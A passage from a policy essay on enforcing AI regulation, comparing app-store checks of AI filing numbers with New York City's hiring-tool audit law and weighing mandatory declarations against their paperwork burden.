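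People could also mistake a filing number for proof of safety, as a bank might with a certificate of complete filings. A parent who saw the number on a chatbot's page might assume the government had approved the chatbot for children.

But a mechanical check is enough to find companies that haven't filed. In an invented example, an app store receives 10,000 AI apps, of which 200 have no filing. If each check costs $2, the store spends $20,000 to find all 200, or $100 for each one. By contrast, the Cornell students spent up to 310 hours and couldn't identify any employer that had definitely broken the law.

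Dishonest developers can get around the check. They could copy another company's filing number, which would fool an employee who didn't look at the name beside it. They could also file with one model and later switch to another, which an app store would have trouble detecting. Or they can avoid app stores by offering their service on a website. The check will therefore catch careless developers more often than determined ones, and those it catches won't necessarily have the most dangerous products.

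Even so, a cheap routine that catches careless developers is better than a search that can't identify anyone.

New York City couldn't copy this approach without changes. A job site such as Indeed could refuse to carry an employer's advertisements until the employer had posted an audit, but the employer could say it didn't use a tool the law covers, and the site couldn't check. Wright and colleagues suggest two changes that would help. The law could cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the score, and employers could send their audits to a common repository in a standard format.

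Even then, an employer might be missing from the repository because it used no such tool. The city could fix this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a declaration, even if it had nothing to report. A job site would then need to check only whether the declaration existed. If an employer falsely declared that it had no tool, its own recruiters or its software vendor could expose the lie.

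The drawback would be a large number of forms with nothing to report, the kind of paperwork that the American car safety regulator dropped in 2025. That is a serious objection when a law covers thousands of employers, but it would be much weaker for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies could plausibly be large enough to have to file.
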